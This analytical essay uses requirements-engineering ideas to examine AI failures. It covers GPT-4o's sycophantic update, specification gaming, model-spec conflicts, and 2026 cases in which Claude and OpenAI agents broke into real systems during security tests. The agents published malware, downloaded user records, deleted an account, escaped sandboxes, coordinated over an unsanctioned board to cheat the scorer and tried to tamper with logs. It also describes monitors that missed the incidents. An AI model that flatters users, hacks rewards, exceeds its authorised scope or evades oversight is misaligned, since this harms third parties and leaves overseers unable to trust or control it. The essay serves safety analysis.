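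The doubts came from people who had talked with the model at length, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI and the *Times* differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The *Times* reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result.

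OpenAI did not require models to be tested for sycophancy before release. Its managers had to weigh favourable numbers against a few experts' impressions, and they relied on the numbers. The company later said this was "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

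The previous version, from late March, was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said so at the time, complaining about "the last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't measure the harm done by the April update, because it was fully in service for only about three days and the conversations stretched over months and several versions.

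### Did harmless changes combine into a harmful one?

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. This loosely resembles a component-interaction accident, though the changes were all made to one model's training, rather than to separate parts of a working system. It can be shown with simple arithmetic that individually beneficial changes can be harmful when combined.

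Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan, and the model could give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary reward signal favours the candid answer by 0.20 points, while users' ratings favour the flattering one by 0.40. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Change to the training | Candid answer's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Add users' ratings, with a weight of 0.3 | 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
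| Halve the weight of the primary signal | 0.10 |
| Make both changes | 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02 |

The candid answer still gets the higher reward if either change is made alone, but the flattering answer gets it if both are made. Each change alone would pass a test that recorded only which answer scored higher. A test that measured the margin would show the candid answer's lead shrinking after the first change.

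The April 2025 changes may not have interacted in this way. OpenAI's tests did not measure sycophancy, so a change that "looked beneficial" could have made the model more flattering on its own. OpenAI could have separated the effects by training a separate version with each change and measuring flattery in all of them, but its postmortem reports no such comparison. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked. This explanation is simpler, because one badly chosen weight would account for much of the flattery without any interaction between changes. The March version was also already too flattering, so the April changes can explain only the increase.

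OpenAI did test the finished combination, whereas Ariane's engineers never tested the real inertial units on the new trajectory. But OpenAI's tests did not measure the right property, so more testing of the same kind would probably not have helped.

### Which of the four did the update meet?

| Standard | Did the update meet it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Probably, taken as a whole | Training favours highly rated answers, and users tended to rate agreeable ones highly |
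| Release tests | Mostly | Good results on standard questions and with trial users; doubts from expert testers did not block release |
| Model Spec | No | It broke the rule against sycophancy |
| What OpenAI wanted | No | OpenAI withdrew it within days |

The first verdict is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the model's reward scores. OpenAI says it also considers agreement with the Model Spec when it chooses reward signals. A flattering answer may therefore have lost points on one signal but gained more on another, and still had a high total.

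The third verdict is much firmer. Under the Model Spec dated 11 April 2025, the model should act as "a firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about fast food in a hotel room. An answer that praises the poem's vivid details counts as a violation because it does not point out that the poem lacks the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. Users can override a rule of this kind only by explicit instruction, so a user who wants only praise may ask for it, but a thumbs-up from thousands of other people does not count as that request.

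The Model Spec passes the test that the earlier cases suggested, because it existed before the release and OpenAI says it starts from the document when it shapes a model's behaviour. GPT-4o probably did what its training rewarded, but it did not meet the Model Spec, so the update was a component failure unless the training objective is taken as the specification.

Boeing's requirement that MCAS have no "objectionable interaction" with the pilot was too vague to test, but OpenAI's rule was easier to check. An engineer could have given the model a hundred defective haikus and counted how often it mentioned the defect. OpenAI was researching related problems but had not made that research part of its release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to the *Times*.

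In terms of the condition K, S ⊢ R, training on users' ratings relied on the domain assumption that people give a thumbs-up to answers that serve them well. This is often true, but it is least reliable when the helpful answer is unwelcome. OpenAI also admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B tests look good. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating. But the old incentive remained. In October the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

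### What a high score leaves open

Willison (2025), in a blog post named after OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared that account to a good report on a software outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". Engineers repaired Mars Polar Lander's program by adding one line, but nobody had written a line that made GPT-4o flatter people. So OpenAI first gave the model new instructions and then replaced it with an older version.

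Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's answers score well, rather than producing a written rule that a programmer could read. Many different sets of numbers would score about equally well on the same training data but can behave differently in situations the data did not cover. Which set training produces depends partly on chance and partly on which kinds of pattern the training method learns most easily.

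Two kinds of error follow from this way of building things, and researchers had described both before ChatGPT existed.

*Specification gaming* is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designers intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected about 60 examples by April 2020 (*Specification gaming*, 2020). In one, from 2017, a simulated robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching it. If both blocks are 3 cm tall, that face ends up 3 cm above the table whether the arm stacks the red block on the blue one or turns it upside down on the table. Both earn the same reward, and flipping is much easier, so the arm learned to flip the block.

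Human judgement can be gamed, just as a formula can. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the person rating it thought it had grasped the object. They add that a better training method may find a loophole that a worse one would miss, so getting the objective right matters more as methods improve.

In *goal misgeneralisation*, a model learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended goal in new situations. This can happen even when the objective is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a software agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, gaining points for each correct sphere and losing points for each wrong one. During training, it had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, so following the partner always worked.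 The researchers then substituted a partner that visited them in the wrong order. The agent kept following and kept losing points, although it could observe its losses, and it would usually have done better by standing still.

The reward had been correct throughout, but in training the agent had earned the same score for following its partner as for visiting the spheres in the right order, and it had learned to follow. It still steered skilfully round obstacles, so it had not just broken down. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of ability rather than a misgeneralised goal. Their definition requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new situation and that its behaviour fit some other goal, but not that the model want anything.

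More varied training can help. In a simple game from the same paper, agents collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-move games, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, but agents trained on 100-move games did not. The researchers could fix this because they knew which situation the training lacked.

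GPT-4o's flattery looks more like specification gaming than goal misgeneralisation, because the ratings probably rewarded it. If it had been pure goal misgeneralisation, the reward would have penalised flattery during training, and the model would have flattered people only in kinds of conversation that training hadn't covered. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a flawed objective and a misgeneralised goal can occur together, and the evidence doesn't exclude that here. OpenAI says the update also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, but doesn't say whether users had rewarded this too or whether the model had extended a habit of agreeing to cases the ratings never covered.

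A more recent result suggests that training a model for one quality can also change others. *Pander Score* (2026), a proposal for measuring sycophancy, cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper titled "Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy". A developer might reasonably ask for warmth, and OpenAI had said that it adjusted GPT-4o's personality to make it feel more intuitive. If the finding holds for commercial models, a developer who rewarded friendliness and never rewarded a false statement could still get a model that agrees with false statements more often.

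### Rules that pull against each other

The rule against flattery was clear, but other parts of a behaviour document may be ambiguous or contradictory, which makes it hard to say what meeting the document would involve. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for such parts.

They started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "task adherence" or "responsible creativity". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three AI models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will save 50 per cent. For each request, the models also wrote versions in which the user leans towards one of the values. This produced over 410,000 scenarios,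 about 300,000 of which the researchers identified as sufficiently different from each other.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the scenarios. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values, and the researchers measured the spread of the twelve models' scores. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

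Companies may want different things, so disagreement between their models does not by itself show a fault in anyone's document. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked five OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, against the Model Spec. Three AI models judged by majority vote whether each answer was acceptable. All five models failed in 1.1 per cent of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1 per cent of scenarios where they disagreed strongly with each other. Within that second group, the rate rose from 0.7 per cent where disagreement was lowest to 9.7 per cent where it was highest.

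The reasoning is that if five models try very different answers and the judges reject them all, perhaps no acceptable answer exists. Some of the examples support this. The Model Spec tells a model to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid giving dangerous help. When a request could serve either research or harm, the model breaches one of these principles whether it answers or refuses. In other cases the Model Spec gave no guidance. When asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models declined. Some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves and others offered no alternative, but the judges passed all the responses.

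The percentages depend heavily on who judges. Any two judges agreed on only 68 to 77 per cent of answers. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, the 9.7 per cent would have been 49.4 per cent. One disputed answer gave a parent an outline for teaching science at home without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted it because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because the omissions were misleading. The researchers attribute most such disputes to different readings of the Model Spec rather than carelessness, which supports their claim that the wording is unclear.

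Their main inference is weaker. Five models from one company may fail together because they share a fault in training, even where the document is clear. The April update shows that a model can break an unambiguous rule. Counting failures therefore cannot distinguish a bad document from bad training, and somebody has to read the cases, as Zhang and colleagues did for a selection. They also wrote their scenarios to be difficult, so the figures do not show how often ordinary users run into a contradiction.

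When two rules contradict each other, no model can satisfy both, however well its developers train it. Zave and Jackson's conditions for finished requirements include a proof that the statements are consistent. Nobody can prove this for a long document in ordinary language, so a search like this one for counterexamples is probably the best substitute.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

By October 2026 researchers had much better measurements of sycophancy than OpenAI used in April 2025. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 controlled trials. In each trial, after the model had answered a question, a user pushed back with one scripted line and the model answered again. They also ran the same exchange without that line and subtracted the rate at which the model changed its answer anyway.

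The next table shows how many percentage points the pushback added to the rate of changed answers for four models on 240 short moral dilemmas.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly doubts the answer, without giving another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

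GPT-5 mini would rank as by far the most sycophantic of the four models in a test that used only stated opinions, but near the bottom in one that used only mild doubt. Across the ten models in the main comparison, the two kinds of pushback produced almost unrelated rankings. Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers under either kind.

Claude Sonnet 5's average of 25.5 also hides a serious weakness, because it covers all 240 dilemmas, most of which the model answered the same way every time. On the ten where its own answers had been most divided, a stated opinion raised the rate of changed answers by 91.7 points. The hard personal decisions that users bring to ChatGPT or Claude are probably more like those ten dilemmas than the average one.

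Huang and Zhang do not treat the consensus answers to the moral dilemmas as the truth, so they do not score a change of mind there as right or wrong. They also ran similar trials on arithmetic, where the correct answer is known. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Both would add to a simple count of changed answers, but only the second kind of change would breach the Model Spec's rule that facts should not depend on how a user phrases the question.

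Unprompted praise, GPT-4o's most visible fault, needs a different test. Anthropic uses an automated one that scores excessive praise, agreement and apology from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports Anthropic's averages from about 4,000 trials per model as 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.60 for its successor, Opus 5.5. Both scores are low, but Anthropic designed the test and ran it on its own models, and the averages are reported without margins of error. The figures also include no score for the April 2025 GPT-4o update, so they don't show how much less these models flatter people than it did.

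## AI agents that broke into real organisations during tests, 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. It later found a fourth case. Unlike the GPT-4o update, which broke a rule that OpenAI had written down, these tests lacked the rule that mattered most, because nobody had told the models which computers they were allowed to attack.

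Before it releases a model, Anthropic runs these tests to learn how capable an attacker the model could be. The models worked as *agents*, choosing and carrying out long series of actions without a person approving each one. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but were given no limits on where to look for the flag. The test environment did have internet access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside contractor that had built it, knew this.

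Anthropic discovered the three incidents only when it reviewed its past tests. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found all three incidents. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins. The review missed some runs, and in August staff who were collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found another incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no further case as serious. METR (2026) also checked its own tests and said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

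### The sealed environment as a domain assumption

The safety of these tests can be written in the form K, S ⊢ R.

- R: the model attacks only systems that belong to the exercise.
- S: the model looks for the flag.
- K: every system that the model can reach belongs to the exercise.

As long as the test environment was cut off from real systems, the model could not attack them, whatever it did. The Therac-20's independent circuits had similarly kept software errors from harming patients. Once the model could reach real systems, preventing attacks depended on the specification, which did not identify the systems that were off limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

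The sentence about internet access stated an assumption about the environment (K) and added nothing to the specification (S). It could not isolate the test environment, just as Boeing's four-second assumption could not make pilots react faster. It also gave the models a reason to explain away evidence that they were online. Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), which still apply if someone leaves a connection open, instead of as claims ("You do not have internet access").

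Another assumption was that the model could complete the task, or at least give up. In two of the four cases, the target became unreachable during the test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally put its target out of action and tried to end the task, but a configuration error had disabled the command to do so. It tried seven more times before its session ended. In the other case, an unreleased research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. When Anthropic replayed that run with a working way to quit and a promise that quitting would not be penalised, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

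It is less clear who was responsible for making K true. Irregular built the environment, and Anthropic told the models that it was sealed. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, which doesn't establish whether Irregular breached an instruction or never received one. Either company could have tested the connection before the first run. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

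| Part | What it was supposed to do | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Find the flag | It kept to this task, but Anthropic later judged its conduct misaligned |
| Task instructions | Describe the exercise and its limits | No. They contained a false statement and set no limits |
| Test environment | Keep the exercise off the internet | No |
| Contractor | Build the environment as agreed | Unclear, because the two companies understood the arrangement differently |
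| Monitoring | Review a sample of transcripts afterwards | Probably, but it missed all four incidents |

The environment did not work as Anthropic thought it did, so it failed its specification if the specification was Anthropic's understanding. It could still have met the specification if that was what Irregular believed it had agreed to build. The test plan required little monitoring. Anthropic generally did not use a live monitor for tests run in a contractor's environment, although each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, which would have given one plenty of time to intervene.

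### What the models saw, and what they did

All four models came across signs that they had left the exercise.

| Model | Response to signs that a target was real | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Considered briefly that some machines might be unrelated to the exercise | Went on until it had used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Recognised a real company | Went on in all four runs |
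| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then dismissed the idea | Went on until the session timed out |
| Internal research model | Investigated at length and decided that the internet was a replica; much later recognised a real company | Stopped when it recognised the company |

No person took part in the runs, so the models had nobody to ask, and the careful choice was to stop. Opus 4.7 instead downloaded user records from a company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and in one run it deleted a user's account. Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, a public site where programmers get code to install. Fifteen outside systems installed it within an hour, before the site removed it. The model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database.

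In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that what they encountered was simulated. By September it had changed its view, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models had written about them. Its researchers had since replayed the runs with altered evidence and found that the models showed *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

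The case against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Early in its run it wrote that publishing the software would be wrong if this were the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. The researchers showed each piece of output from the run to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run itself, only about 1 per cent of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement to that effect.

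Part of that gap is reasonable. The copies had not read that there was no internet access, and a model that has read this and trusts its instructions should need more evidence that the internet is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts out 99 per cent sure that everything is simulated, and that each clue is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. It should still be about 96 per cent sure after one clue, but only about 28 per cent sure after four independent clues. The clues in the run were not independent, since one thorough simulation would account for many of them. But the run lasted almost 1,900 actions, and once the model was online it never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

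A more telling experiment altered what Mythos 5 saw just before it committed to publishing the software. When given extra signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent. It went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of replays either way. If it had gone ahead because it mistakenly believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it more careful. It stopped publishing by the original route only when told outright that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays. Mythos 5 behaved as if it needed proof that a target was real before it would stop, whereas a safe agent would stop unless it had proof that the target was simulated.

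Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, because it could reach the site and the name matched. In unaltered replays it acted against the site 69 per cent of the time, and a record showing that the business was years old barely changed this. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23 per cent, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A direct prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero, so this model would probably have respected a scope clause. It should also have recognised that it had no permission, because when researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it answered every time that nobody had.

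Anthropic wrote in its July report that clear instructions on scope would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether. A later experiment with Mythos 5 gives some reason to doubt this. A reminder to touch only the named systems stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 per cent after three more turns. A rule in the first message might therefore become less effective over a long run. However, the researchers inserted the reminder when the model was already on its way to causing harm, and a model given the rule from the start might not have begun acting that way.

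The research model was the only one to stop because a target was real, but the replays make this look more like luck. When replayed from the point where it had recognised the company, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of cases. In July, Anthropic had seen the model's decision to stop as a possible sign that newer models behave better.

### An engineering mistake or a careless model?

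In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos drew the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure as from the Hugging Face breach, which he had described as more a story about containment than about an attacker. Anthropic still partly agrees, writing in September that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

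That is very likely true, but it does not clear the models. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that involved no false claim about its surroundings. The testers had deliberately given it internet access.

The models also behaved very differently under similar conditions. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and ran each of eight models through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, and the other seven did so in 12 to 39 per cent. A flawed exercise alone cannot explain a gap that wide. The absolute figures are less informative, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and because the models' statements that the surroundings were fake were correct.

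Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's conduct but named a gap in its training as a likely contributor. The company had trained two versions of the model, only one of which had practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out that training a mistake. OpenAI had likewise released its flattering GPT-4o update because users preferred it, despite a few testers' doubts.

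Training may also have taught the models to expect a simulation. Many of their training tasks used imitation websites and programs, so the models were usually right to assume that a task wasn't real. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used that assumption to excuse reckless or dishonest acts. The assumption became dangerous when the models reached real systems, just as an assumption in Ariane 4's software became dangerous when the software was reused on Ariane 5.

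The blame therefore differs from case to case. The early Opus 4.6 comes closest to an obedient model in a badly built test, since it tried to leave eight times and could not, although it gave little thought to whose machines it was entering. A missing clause and Opus 4.7's failure to question its authority both contributed to the second case. The open connection gave Mythos 5 its opportunity, but the experiments are strong evidence that it was not just misinformed.

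### Repairs and later tests

By 31 August Anthropic had asked outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to check that the task can be solved, and to state in every prompt what is in scope. Testers also have to run a live monitor that alerts a person and ends the test if the model oversteps. The first two measures check domain assumptions, and the third adds the missing statement of scope to the specification, S.

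Anthropic also tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after the event, which would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the situation as unreal. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. A monitor that relies on the model's own account of the situation can fail for the same reason as the model, much as Ariane's backup unit failed on the same number as the primary. Anthropic says its newer live monitors catch such behaviour reliably.

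In November the company released Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

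Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have had access to Anthropic's internal systems since October and can publish without its approval, apart from limited redactions. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covered AI's role in speeding up research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report was separate from the investigation of the incidents.

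### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents were also taking cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that in July 2026 its models got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. A weakness in the controls made the escape possible, but the agents' own actions made K false, whereas at Anthropic K was false before the models began.

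The agents also got around the separation between them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used the board to help one another cheat. Within four hours they had a method that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept such cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it.

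This was large-scale specification gaming, and it is hard to describe as obedience. OpenAI itself calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The Claude models, by contrast, worked alone and kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given. According to Anthropic, they never tried to hide what they had done.

The harm depended on many agents acting together, as in a component-interaction accident, but here the isolation failed and the agents cheated. The monitoring did give a warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop.

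According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*, the causes the company listed included persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, which also appeared in Anthropic's cases. The company also listed unauthorised communication and *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward in training without doing the task. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the attack, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked Hugging Face, but a model that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks open to cheating did so in 38 per cent of runs. This shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not that it did so at OpenAI.

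OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind it had emerged more than two months earlier. The outside investigators could say little about how the behaviour began. They had six days at OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The web version of the investigators' report gives a wider period, starting on 26 June, but this still excludes May, when OpenAI says the behaviour first appeared.

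## Finding flawed requirements before an accident

Anthropic learned that its test instructions needed a clause on scope only after its models had broken into real companies. A hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could reach a hazard, should find such gaps earlier. In one traditional form, engineers list the ways each part could break and work out what would follow. For a leg sensor on Mars Polar Lander, they would list "no signal at touchdown" and "signal stuck on". They would probably not list "brief signal when the legs spring out", because a sensor that is working correctly can produce that signal.

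In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024), an engineer at MIT, attributes the omission to the way traditional methods count an event only if it departs from intended or specified behaviour. They therefore miss dangers that the specification itself creates. Thomas says every component of the lander performed exactly as designed. That is too strong, because the program breached the system requirements, but his point holds for the sensor.

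These methods also assume that a part behaves the same alone as in the whole system, and that engineers can combine the probabilities of separate breakdowns into a probability of system failure. For Ariane 5's two inertial units, that probability would have been unrelated to the actual danger. The problem is partly how engineers habitually use these methods, since a fault tree can include events other than breakdowns, and the lander's experts included an early touchdown signal in theirs. But by about 2000, Leveson had watched engineers carry out safety analyses diligently for years with little apparent effect on accidents. She developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in response.

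### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the method into four steps.

1. *Define the losses and hazards.* A loss is anything the people concerned find unacceptable, such as a death or a failed mission. Hazards must describe the whole system, so "the aircraft is too close to another aircraft" qualifies and "the brakes fail" does not.
2. *Draw who controls what.* The diagram shows each controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, with its commands running downwards and the information it receives running upwards.
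3. *List the unsafe commands.* For each command, the analysts look for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard if the controller did not give it, gave it wrongly, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or kept it up for too long or too short a time.
4. *Find the causes.* The analysts work out why a controller might give each unsafe command, and why a safe command might not be carried out.

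The circumstances matter in the third step because few commands are always dangerous. An aircraft needs the automatic braking command after landing, but the same command during take-off could cause a crash. The handbook claims that its four types of unsafe command are provably complete. Even if they are, this guarantees only that every unsafe command belongs to one of the types, and the analysts still have to identify the circumstances that make a command unsafe.

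In the fourth step, analysts consider four reasons a controller might give an unsafe command: it has broken down, its decision rule is flawed, another controller has given it an unsafe command, or its model of the situation is wrong. The last reason applies to programs as well as people, because programs also store values that represent the state of the world. New practitioners often get stuck at this step, and Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal procedure to help them and to expose gaps in their work.

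Under the method's rules, analysts must not leave out an unsafe command because a safeguard exists or because somebody will probably react in time. Boeing's engineers therefore could not have counted on pilots to react quickly when listing the dangers of MCAS. The diagram also "does not assume obedience", so an arrow from a person to a machine means only that the person can send a command.

### The lander's engine-stop command

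The loss to prevent is the loss of the lander. Two hazards could cause it:

- H1: the lander reaches the ground faster than it can withstand.
- H2: the lander tips over on the ground.

The flight software controls the engines, using data from the leg sensors and the radar. Controllers on Earth cannot help, because the descent is over in less time than a radio signal takes to reach Mars. The next table covers one command, "stop the engines".

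| How the command could be unsafe | Circumstances | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The lander has touched down | H2 |
| Given wrongly | The lander is still above the ground | H1 |
| Given at the wrong time | More than 50 milliseconds have passed since touchdown | H2 |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply, because the software gives the command once | None |

Each entry describes the true state of the lander. "The software wrongly registers a landing" would be a mistake in this table, because that error is a cause and belongs in the next step.

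Now take the second row. The software would stop the engines above the ground if its stored value for "landed" were true too early. Several things could bring this about:

- A sensor is stuck on.
- A wiring fault produces a touchdown signal.
- Something other than the ground moves a leg, such as the jolt when the legs spring out.
- The software treats an old signal as a current one.

The lander's engineers had tested for a stuck sensor. The last two causes together probably destroyed the lander, and neither requires anything to break.

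Turning the unsafe command round gives a first constraint: *the software must not stop the engines while the lander is above the ground.* This is correct but of little use to a programmer, because the software cannot sense the ground directly. The causes make it possible to write something more precise:

> The software must discard every touchdown signal received before the radar detects a height of 40 metres. After that, it must stop the engines only when two consecutive new readings from one working sensor show a touchdown.

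A tester can check this by sending the program a 30-millisecond touchdown signal at 1,500 metres and confirming that the engines are still running below 40 metres. The constraint is also compatible with the 50-millisecond limit, because the software reads the sensors every 10 milliseconds and so gets two positive readings within 20 milliseconds of a real touchdown. That leaves 30 milliseconds for the engines to stop.

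The constraint needs the same analysis. If the radar never detected the 40-metre altitude, the software would ignore a real touchdown, so somebody has to decide what it should do without a radar reading. The constraint also depends on a new domain assumption, that nothing but the ground produces two positive readings during the last 40 metres.

In terms of K, S ⊢ R, the fourth step searches for statements in K that might be false. It can lead analysts to ask what else could produce a touchdown signal, but only someone who knows the sensors can answer. The engineer responsible for the lander's sensors was absent when the project reviewed the touchdown code, and an STPA session without him might also have missed the false signal.

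### An AI agent with access to live systems

Suppose that an online shop lets an AI agent maintain its databases, including deleting data that the shop no longer needs. (The example is invented.) The loss to prevent is the permanent loss of customers' orders, and the hazard is that the shop has no usable copy of them. A member of staff controls the agent, and the agent controls the databases. The command "delete" could be unsafe in these ways:

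- *Not given.* The agent leaves duplicate records in place until the disk is full and the shop can no longer save new orders.
- *Given wrongly.* The agent deletes a database that the shop is still using.
- *Wrong time.* The agent deletes the old database before anyone has checked the new copy.
- *Wrong duration.* The agent goes on deleting after the member of staff has told it to stop.

The agent might mistake the live database for a test copy and delete it. The cause could be an outdated note, two databases with similar names, or training in which nearly every database was an imitation. Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 made similar mistakes about real companies. The analysis also has to cover the person supervising the agent, whose "stop" command may come too late if the agent can delete a thousand tables while someone reads the first alert.

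These causes lead to two constraints:

> The agent must treat a database as live unless a named member of staff has listed it as a test copy.

> No deletion may take effect until a separate program, which the agent cannot alter, has confirmed that a tested backup exists.

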